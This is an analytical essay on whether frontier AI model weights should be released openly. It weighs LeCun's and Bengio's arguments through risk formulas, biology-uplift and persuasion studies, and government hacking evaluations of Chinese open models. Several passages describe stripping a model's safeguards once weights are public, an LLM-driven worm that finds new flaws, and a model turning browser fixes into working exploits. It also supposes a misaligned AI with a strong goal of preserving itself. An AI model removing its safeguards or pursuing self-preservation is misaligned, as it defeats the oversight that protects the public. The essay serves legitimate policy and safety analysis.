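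LeCun came close to supporting the machine gun comparison by accident when he answered an objection to open-source AI with the example of a country that he thinks copes badly with widely available weapons. In an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, he repeated that good AI would take down bad AI, as police and armies deal with criminals. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which no one would have in a world of open-source AI. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo quotes LeCun's reply that in the United States "you can buy a gun anywhere" and that many people have access to "insanely powerful weapons". When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said he considered it a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

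A harder problem for all these comparisons is whether a model is more like knowledge or a device. Democracies restrict devices fairly freely but are reluctant to restrict knowledge. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, drew this distinction for nuclear technology at Ai4 in August 2026, saying that physicists generally publish their work while governments tightly control materials such as uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

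Bengio's example of a virus genome falls between the two, because it is only information but gives a well-equipped laboratory most of what it would need to make the virus. He assumed that most readers would refuse to publish it, but scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s and the 1918 influenza genome in 2005. They judged that the benefit to research outweighed the risk.

Model weights have some properties of books and some of machines. Like a book, they cost almost nothing to copy, and using them doesn't deplete them. In that respect, releasing weights is worse than selling uranium, because a shop can stop selling uranium and its customers have only what they bought, whereas people can keep copying released weights. Like a machine, a model can also do work, such as searching a network for flaws, which a textbook on computer security can't do.

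Whether a model is closer to knowledge or to a device probably depends on the danger. A biological attack requires laboratory work that a model can explain but not carry out, so the model is closer to knowledge. For this reason, NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report on open weights, says experts should judge the help a model gives within the whole process of making a weapon. Hinton's comparison fits cyberattacks best, because they take place entirely on computers and a model that can both write and run one is fully a device.

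At most, the comparison shows that nobody should post a model on the internet if it is as dangerous as fissile material. It cannot show that any actual model is that dangerous. Dario Amodei, who shared many of Bengio's worries, told the same Senate hearing that the risks of the open models released by July 2023 were "relatively limited", and that he was concerned about what would come in two or three years.

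### A formula for catastrophe

In his FAQ, Bengio set out the risk without weapons. He asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- **A:** within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone on Earth will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
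- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

By superhuman he meant better than people at a vast array of tasks. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, since he also counted severe damage to democracy and human rights. Writing PA for the probability of A, and so on, he approximated the risk as

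PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the chance that neither does. The last part is the chance that the defences fail. Suppose someone chooses 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for D. Then

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56

1 − 0.56 = 0.44

0.5 × 0.44 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.044

or 4.4%. These values are an illustration, and Bengio asked readers to supply their own. The formula is exact only if B and C are independent, but that matters little here. If C always happened whenever B did, the result would be 3%, and if the two never happened together it would be 5%.

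Bengio suggested polling experts and averaging the whole product over their answers. The order matters. For example, two equally credible experts might both put the chance of B or C at 0.44, but the worried one gives A 0.9 and D 0.5, while the relaxed one gives A 0.1 and D 0.9. Multiplying first gives 19.8% and 0.4%, for an average of about 10%. Averaging the answers first and then multiplying gives only 6.6%, because it doesn't account for the fact that people who expect superhuman AI soon also tend to doubt the defences. A poll that reported a separate average for each question would therefore understate the experts' average estimate of the risk.

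LeCun would accept B more readily than A or C, since he doesn't deny that some people would misuse AI. He rejects A, or at least the date, because he expects human-level intelligence to take a decade or much longer, although Bengio's written testimony names him among those who thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He also rejects C. He told Perrigo that giving a machine an urge to dominate would be "really stupid" and that nobody would buy the result. He has great confidence in D because he expects good AI to outmatch bad AI. Someone with these views might put A at 0.05, B at 0.2, C at 0.01 and D at 0.99. That gives a risk of about one in 10,000, roughly 1/400 of the risk in the first example. This gap is much larger than any single disagreement between LeCun and Bengio because their differences multiply.

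Statement A also creates a problem for Bengio's own side. If a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman system from scratch, a rich criminal group might be able to as well, and withholding other developers' weights would not stop it. Bengio recognized this, and suggested in his FAQ that developers of the most dangerous general systems should withhold the code and some of the important engineering tricks as well as the weights. He told the senators that a rich bad actor could turn code from a university into something dangerous, and he wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have for medicine. These proposals go well beyond restricting downloads of weights, and come closer to what LeCun feared when he accused people of wanting to put AI research "under lock and key".

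### What happens when a million people hold the weights

After giving the formula, Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would lower the overall probability "by almost as much". He did not give the reason there, but statements B and C are about whether anyone on Earth does something, which becomes more likely as more people are able to do it.

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, whether by malice or by mistake. If there are N holders who act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

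1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.9% |

These numbers are also only illustrative, since nobody knows the chance for a single holder and it certainly varies between holders. But they show why Bengio is not reassured by the observation that most people are decent. In the example, every holder is 99.9999% safe, yet a million of them are more likely than not to produce a disaster. The example also supports his remark about access. Cutting the number of holders by a factor of 1,000, from a million to a thousand, reduces the risk by a factor of about 630, which is "almost as much".

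The calculation does not quite show that weights should stay private, because closed models can also have many users. Bengio noted that ChatGPT already had over 100 million. A closed developer tries to make each user less dangerous by refusing some requests and closing some accounts. With 100 million users, it would have to reduce the risk from each one to one in a billion to keep the total risk below 10%. If superhuman systems were as dangerous as Bengio feared, this arithmetic implies that selling everyone access through a website would also be reckless, and he did say that such systems should not be available to everyone.

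Who holds the models matters as well as how many people do. A licensing system that vets people could do better than the table suggests, because it would exclude some of the most dangerous people first. But if the weights leak, the system could do worse, because people who go to the trouble of stealing them are unlikely to be harmless. In 2024 Bengio wrote that leading AI laboratories lacked a strong security culture and would need very strong digital and physical protection as AI approached human level.

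LeCun's best reply is that wider access puts AI in more defenders' hands, so PD may rise along with the danger. Suppose defences stop half of all attempted catastrophes when there are a thousand holders, which makes the overall risk about 0.05%. With a million holders, defences would have to stop more than 99.9% of attempts to bring the risk back down to that level. If release makes an attempt hundreds of times more likely, defences have to fail hundreds of times less often. That is a lot to expect, though it may not be absurd for something like spam.

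If the chance for each holder is one in a trillion, however, a million holders bring the total only to one in a million, and the ordinary benefits of open models could easily outweigh that. LeCun holds roughly this view. Bengio can use the access argument to show how risk grows with the number of holders, but he still needs the formula, or something like it, to show that the risk is large enough to matter.

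Bengio had another reason to doubt that wide access would improve defences in time. In the FAQ, he worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, uses it to train a system at scale, and gets something far more intelligent than any other AI. No comparable good AI would then exist to stop it. He wrote that the people in charge would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and he wanted a committee, not a single person, to make the important decisions about what to ask the system during its first tests. LeCun doubts that anyone would get so far ahead, because breakthroughs spread quickly. If he is right, having many good systems is more useful, but dangerous systems would also spread quickly.

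### What release makes permanent

In Paris in June 2023, LeCun said that if a system turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build" it. Eleven days later, Bengio included an objection in almost the same words in his FAQ. He answered that people can be greedy or malicious, and that they may also fail to notice the danger. He cited the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

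A developer has fewer ways to deal with a danger discovered after release if it has published the model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2025) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was soon being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to use it, but it could not have recalled the copies they already had.

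LeCun expected any dangerous machine to have an off switch. The owner of a closed model can turn it off, but each copy of a released model has to be turned off separately, and nobody knows where all the copies are. Anyone who holds released weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer built into them.

Testing before release reduces this problem but does not remove it. Amodei told the senators that it was hard to detect all the bad behaviour a system is capable of without first giving it to many users, "which is what creates the risk". People also find new uses for old models, which the developer's tests may not have covered. In the spring of 2023, a program called Auto-GPT turned OpenAI's chat models into agents that acted on the internet by themselves, something they had not been designed to do. Auto-GPT was not very effective, and Amodei saw little danger in it yet.

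An invented example shows why and when irreversibility favours waiting. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm if the weights were public. Releasing it immediately has an expected harm of 50 units. Suppose that waiting a year would lose the public 10 units of benefit, but that restricted use during that year would reveal the flaw four times out of five. The expected loss from waiting is then 20 units, made up of the 10 units of lost benefit and 10 units of expected harm from an undetected flaw. If the chance of a flaw is only 1%, the expected loss is 10 units from immediate release and 12 from waiting, so releasing immediately is better. Waiting is justified only when the danger is fairly likely or very large, so the argument still depends on how dangerous the models are.

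The example also assumes that the developer's decision settles whether the public gets such a model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If another company will release an equally capable model within a year, one company's decision to withhold delays public access by months at most. Defenders can use those months to prepare, but the case for withholding holds fully only if nearly every capable developer withholds, including those in other countries. Bengio reached this conclusion early and called for an international treaty in his Senate testimony.

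### Where Bengio drew the line

Bengio told the senators that governments could control four things: access to an AI system, its alignment with what people want, its raw intellectual power, and the scope of its actions, meaning how much it can do in the world. In his written testimony, he proposed that once a model passes "a critical threshold of competency", only licensed people and organisations should have access to it and its source code.

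Bengio also went further that day than he usually did, by arguing against the release of models like those already available rather than superhuman systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked about threats to the 2024 election, and Bengio replied that someone could cheaply adapt a public model to behave like an internet troll. When Blumenthal asked for remedies, Bengio said that one immediate step was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", and that governments could bring this about because so few companies were able to train them. Meta had released Llama 2 a week earlier.

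A year later he conceded that the release of existing models might well be doing safety more good than harm. This did not flatly contradict his earlier call for a halt to releases, since a model can help both safety researchers and internet trolls, but it was a softer position. He may have come to think that the feared wave of election disinformation mattered less than academics' work with open models, though he did not say so.

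The concession strengthens his case because critics could no longer accuse him of treating every open model as dangerous. But he still has to say when release starts to do more harm than good. He told the senators that companies probably disagreed about what counted as dangerous, and that the government should supply a definition, which was "going to keep moving". By 2024 he was insisting that elected governments, not chief executives, should set the threshold, but that does not give governments a test to apply. A threshold set too low would suppress models that help research, while a regulator that set it too high would discover the mistake only after dangerous models had been released and could not be withdrawn.

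### Who would keep the models

Hinton first answered the question of who should keep the weights, if not the public, in Cambridge in May 2023. He said that if AI is going to be dangerous, "a few big companies – preferably in several different countries" might be the best developers. He wanted governments to force those companies to put a lot of work into safety, but said little about what else they might do with their position. To LeCun, leaving AI to a few companies was the catastrophe that open source was supposed to prevent.

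Bengio has tried harder to answer that objection. In his FAQ, he proposes that neutral international organisations develop the most powerful systems. He described this arrangement as a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A month later he told the Senate he preferred a network of independent laboratories in several countries to a single centre, because different teams would try different approaches. The laboratories would work on defences against rogue AI. He wanted them to be non-profit so that commercial aims would not interfere, and suggested that the G7 countries might start the network.

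He also wanted several countries involved because a democratic government may not stay democratic. No single country, he argued, should have sole power over a superhuman system, and if one partner stopped being democratic, the others would remain. His licensing plan would similarly have required a substantial share of the licensed organisations to serve the public good, through public funding or a binding mission, so that a few corporations did not hold all the licences. In 2024 he added the proposals for outside interests on companies' boards and controlled access for trustworthy researchers.

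The access calculation supports his position. In the earlier example, reducing the number of holders from a million to a thousand lowers the risk from 63% to 0.1%. Going from a thousand to ten lowers it by less than another tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the safety therefore comes from keeping dangerous weights off the public internet, not from restricting them to a single company. If the figures are roughly right, a society could share control among dozens of laboratories and a thousand vetted people with little added risk. The calculation leaves out theft, though, and every additional site is another place the weights could leak from.

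The objection still has force, because hundreds of vetted people are not the public and a licensing agency would choose them. Even Blumenthal, who supported such an agency, feared that the industry might capture it and wanted private citizens to be able to sue as a check. Senator Hawley called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". An international network could also end up limited to rich countries. Bengio wrote in 2024 that poorer countries would have no reason to sign a treaty unless it shared the technology's benefits and ruled out using the technology for domination.

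Bengio's plan depends on governments quickly creating honest institutions that did not exist when he proposed them, while LeCun's depends on the defences holding once everyone has the models. Neither man can point to a case where his remedy has worked for a technology quite like this one. Bengio's plan has one practical advantage: governments can still publish the weights later if the institutions turn out badly. But a government or company that had gained great power from exclusive control would be the least likely to publish them, and by then nobody might be able to force it to.

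### The two men in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Bengio still held his central claim, but he presented open weights as a balance of benefits and risks. In a talk that year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said openness was "not a black and white thing", since developers can share anything from nothing to the full training code and data. Open weights speed up research, including safety research, and he said his own group relied on the leading open models. Open weights also have "a positive political effect", because they share power. But he argued that once models have dangerous abilities, nobody can stop bad actors from using the released ones. He mentioned people who might want humanity to disappear, and said the very powerful models he feared they would get were "not yet out".

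Bengio spent most of the talk on a design he calls Scientist AI, the project of a non-profit he had recently founded. Such a system would try to explain the world and predict the effects of actions, but would have no goals of its own. It could be used to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. An audience member asked whether someone could turn it into an agent by fine-tuning or prompting it. Bengio replied that the design could first improve the monitoring of existing agents and might later help to build safer ones, but that he did not have all the answers. Another person asked whether a superintelligent system would naturally become an agent. He said that it would not, and that the change would be "under our control", a decision for the people running the system.

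That second answer is good if trustworthy people hold the weights. In his FAQ, however, Bengio had noted that someone could easily turn a harmless question-answering system into an autonomous agent by writing a program around it, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. LeCun's objective-driven design has the same weakness, since an owner can switch off its guardrails. Both men hope to make AI safe by design, but either design would protect the public only as long as the owner did not change it. For Bengio, this is a reason to restrict access even to a system that is safe as built.

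He also co-wrote the 22-author paper that Casper and colleagues published in September 2025. It lists 16 unsolved technical problems, with the aim of making release safer, and doesn't call for a ban on open weights. Developers could, for instance, first give outsiders partial access to a model, watch for unexpected uses, and only then publish the weights. This would provide some of the benefit of waiting in the example above.

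Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The early results are mixed. Removing whole areas of science seems to give a model fairly lasting protection, and one team's filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. But another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. Filtering may also do little to prevent hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The authors say that someone with enough determination can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this difficult.

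The paper has many authors, including one from Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what Bengio alone would recommend. But in both the paper and his talk, the danger of releasing a model depends on what it can do, and engineering may be able to remove some of that danger. This view is less restrictive than "avoid releasing more", though Bengio has kept to his position on the most capable systems.

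Hinton's position is harder to follow after 2024. On 5 August 2026 he returned to Ai4 for a keynote discussion with Li and Andrew Ng, where the three debated subjects including open-source models, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*. Ng repeated his 2023 charge that leading AI companies were spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Li called the choice between open and closed artificial and said there were "shades of gray".

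Hinton agreed that there was some fearmongering and that money was involved, but thought there was still a lot to worry about. He argued that companies had spent heavily to persuade the public that regulation is AI's brakes, when it is the steering wheel. He added that men such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg should not choose the rules. Although he had been willing in 2023 to let a few large companies build the technology, he evidently did not think this entitled them to write the rules.

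Neither The Current nor Buntz quotes Hinton on whether companies should release weights, but both news reports are short, and his other remarks suggest he had not softened his position. He described recent work at the University of Toronto on a cheap computer worm that uses a language model. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw on every machine, so closing that flaw stops it. "This one looks around and finds a new security flaw," Hinton said, and he called it scary because it can keep spreading.

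## What tests showed about the danger of released models

Researchers had built the computer worm that Hinton described in August 2026 and had watched it operate. In 2023 and 2024, the three men had little evidence of that kind. Hinton made comparisons with weapons and predicted that AI would soon make it fairly easy to design something like Covid. Bengio gave a formula but no values for its probabilities. LeCun relied on an analogy with the history of Linux and on his forecast that language models would stay limited.

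They also cited some evidence closer to measurement. LeCun told senators in September 2023 that open language models had existed for three years without causing the feared harm, and in March 2024 he told Fridman that studies increasingly found that language models gave no real help with biological weapons. Bengio cited an experiment on persuasion. This evidence all concerned models from 2023 or earlier, but the dispute was mostly about later ones.

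### Marginal risk

A model that answers a question about a deadly virus looks dangerous, but the answer may also be on Wikipedia. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = risk if the weights are public − risk if they are not

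If criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without the model and 103 with it, the marginal risk is three attacks a year. That figure depends on what the open model is compared with. Comparing it with a search engine tests whether the model adds any risk. LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether withholding the weights reduces risk, and testing that requires a comparison with a closed model.

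The 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, so some had an interest in openness. Their framework does not assume that open models are safe, however. It has six steps, which they worked through for software that finds security flaws automatically:

1. Name the threat. Hackers, small groups or governments might use a model to find flaws in other people's software.
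2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies build several layers of protection, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
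4. Show what open models add. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably spot such use, because security staff make the same requests.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already improved one popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. Here the authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the offence–defence balance.

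They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. To show the opposite, a study would have to find that attackers achieved more with an open model than a similar group did with older tools or a closed model, and that this advantage lasted once defenders used the models too.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image generators to depict particular victims, and had produced vast numbers of these images over the previous two years. A closed developer can block such requests, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. The three laureates hardly discussed this harm in their exchanges. LeCun's remark that no harm had materialised was about language models, and would have been false for open models in general.

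The authors also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on biological weapons, for example, offered no evidence of marginal risk. They added that the six studies were not necessarily wrong.

The framework leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, so it cannot test Bengio's fear of a system with a strong goal of preserving itself. It can also miss a danger that builds up gradually. If each of ten releases multiplies the yearly chance of a serious attack by 1.1, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but together the releases multiply the chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

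### Two studies of planning a biological attack

In January 2024 two organisations published experiments with a proper comparison group. LeCun presumably had these in mind when he spoke to Fridman.

One test came from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others each also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

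Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1, unworkable, to 9, flawless. The main measure was

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalises lopsided plans. One that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, not the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). No plan reached the level the experts called satisfactory.

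With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points would be a sizeable improvement on a score of 3.5. The make-up of a team mattered more than its tools. The best plan came from an extra team with long experience of language models, but its chat logs showed that the biological part was good because the team had read academic papers carefully.

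One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The experiment therefore partly measured the developer's safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove such safeguards, so the result is less reassuring about open models than about closed ones.

The other experiment avoided this problem for half of its participants. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a test of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions covering five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and outside experts marked the answers without knowing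 who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because about one in 20 comparisons will pass the usual 5% standard by chance. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. It also pointed out that for a warning system, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

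Neither study detected a clear effect, but this does not show that language models were harmless, and both studies tested only planning and information. Walsh (2024) criticized RAND for announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, a claim that went beyond what the teams had tested.

The studies give LeCun some support on laboratory work. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological terrorism remains rare. RAND counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Something other than a lack of information seems to have held attackers back, probably the difficulty of the practical work.

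LeCun's summary was therefore reasonable for the models of 2023, though a little too confident. The students' small gain did not support Hinton's fear that one "crazy person" could cause chaos, but the students had used the ordinary GPT-4 with its safeguards on. Both research teams also warned that later models might do better.

### Arguing with GPT-4

Bengio's evidence on persuasion came from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Swiss university EPFL. In the version available when he cited it, the researchers paired 820 people in the United States with an opponent for a short written debate on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.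 Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the personal details had 81.7% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a human opponent would succeed half the time, the odds are 1 to 1, and GPT-4's would be 1.817 to 1:

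1.817 / (1 + 1.817) ≈ 64.5%

Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage was 21.3%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

GPT-4 had seen the person's six answers to a survey, not their Facebook page as Bengio said, so the result is in one way more striking than he made it sound. The main finding held up in the peer-reviewed version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which covered 900 people and put the increase at 81.2%, with a 95% range from 26% to 161%. But in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had miscalculated the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details. The corrected difference was not significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

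The experiment is only indirect evidence about releasing weights, because GPT-4 was a closed model. The researchers did not test whether an open model would persuade more people than a closed one, or whether other defences would catch a mass campaign. The experiment would count as a start on the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework.

### OpenAI's warning and its open model

In June 2025, less than a year and a half after OpenAI had reported at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its "high" level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was particularly worried that such models would help people with little scientific training, the group Hinton had in mind. In a blog post, OpenAI said that it was training models to handle sensitive biological requests safely, monitoring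 how people used them, and having experts attack the safeguards. The company considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough.

OpenAI's forecast was about its own unreleased models, so outsiders could not check it. The company did have some reason not to exaggerate the danger, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists. Those safeguards depended on OpenAI's control of the service, so if the forecast was right, a model of that strength would be much more dangerous with public weights.

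Two months later OpenAI released gpt-oss, a weaker model, with open weights. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even these copies did worse than o3, which was below the "high" level in both areas.

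OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public but would not advance them substantially, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

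These tests were clearly better evidence about release than those of 2024, because they were designed on the assumption that attackers would alter the model. They still measured performance on set tasks rather than what a person could do with the model's help, and the developer assessed its own model. The case for releasing gpt-oss also shows how the problem of gradual increases arises in practice. It rested partly on the fact that other companies had already released something similar, and the next developer could make the same argument by citing gpt-oss.

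### Governments test Chinese models

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, and governments had started testing them. The main testers were the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as good overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

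GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI noted that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that had prompted talk in Washington of a ban, and found it significantly less capable of hacking than the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network but never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's code. The strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20 of these tasks.

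By the end of the year an open model had done considerably better. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither could complete the hardest one. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the model's training before publishing the weights. This may have weakened the model, but it evidently kept a great deal of hacking skill.

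On hacking, the British results are close to the American ones. This agreement matters because American officials have an interest in the results, so a reader might suspect CAISI of exaggerating American models' lead. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

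### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap usually work by finding the earliest closed model that was about as good as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. To decide what is "about as good", CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

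CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek selected for its V4 Pro model in 2026, the model seemed about two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, similarly found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests probably measure the gap more accurately, because public questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune their models to do well on them.

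AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking during most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by July 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes three more estimates in its collection *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
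|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking by Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months |

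The last figure covers the period from June, when Anthropic released its model, to November, when Moonshot published the weights. These estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap with the strongest existing systems is larger.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, open models that lag closed ones by four months can handle tasks about half as long, and those that lag by eight months can handle tasks about a fifth as long. This conversion is rough because METR's tasks differ from the ones in these tests.

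The lag matters to Bengio's argument because it gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download similar abilities without the safeguards. But the danger from open models can grow even if the lag stays the same. If closed models become dangerous in June, open ones will be equally dangerous by about the end of the year, unless their developers don't release them or manage to remove the dangerous skills.

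A short lag between closed and open models supports LeCun's argument that open models limit the concentration of power. People willing to use a slightly older model can avoid depending on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and pay less. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a closed model of similar skill, a saving that is also available to criminals.

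The lag also complicates LeCun's claim that the good guys will have better AI. In 2026, defenders could have better AI than criminals partly because the best models were closed and their developers could choose who got full access.

### How the claims of 2023 hold up

LeCun was largely right about the language models that people could download in 2023. The biology studies found that even stronger models gave no clear help, and Kapoor and colleagues found little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. None of these tests supported Hinton's comparison of releasing models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack as a description of existing models, although he may have meant it as a warning about the next ones.

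The forecasts of danger look more accurate. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate he was concerned about what would come in two or three years. OpenAI's biological warning came just under two years later, and the joint test of Kimi K3 came almost exactly three years later. On hacking, Bengio's claim that future open models would be more dangerous in the wrong hands has held up well.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the repaired version reaches users. The result bears on LeCun's comparison with open-source software, because public code lets volunteers fix flaws but also lets an attacker with a capable model use the fixes to find them. It somewhat weakens the assumption that stronger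 models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, though the developers can reduce the danger by sending out updates sooner.

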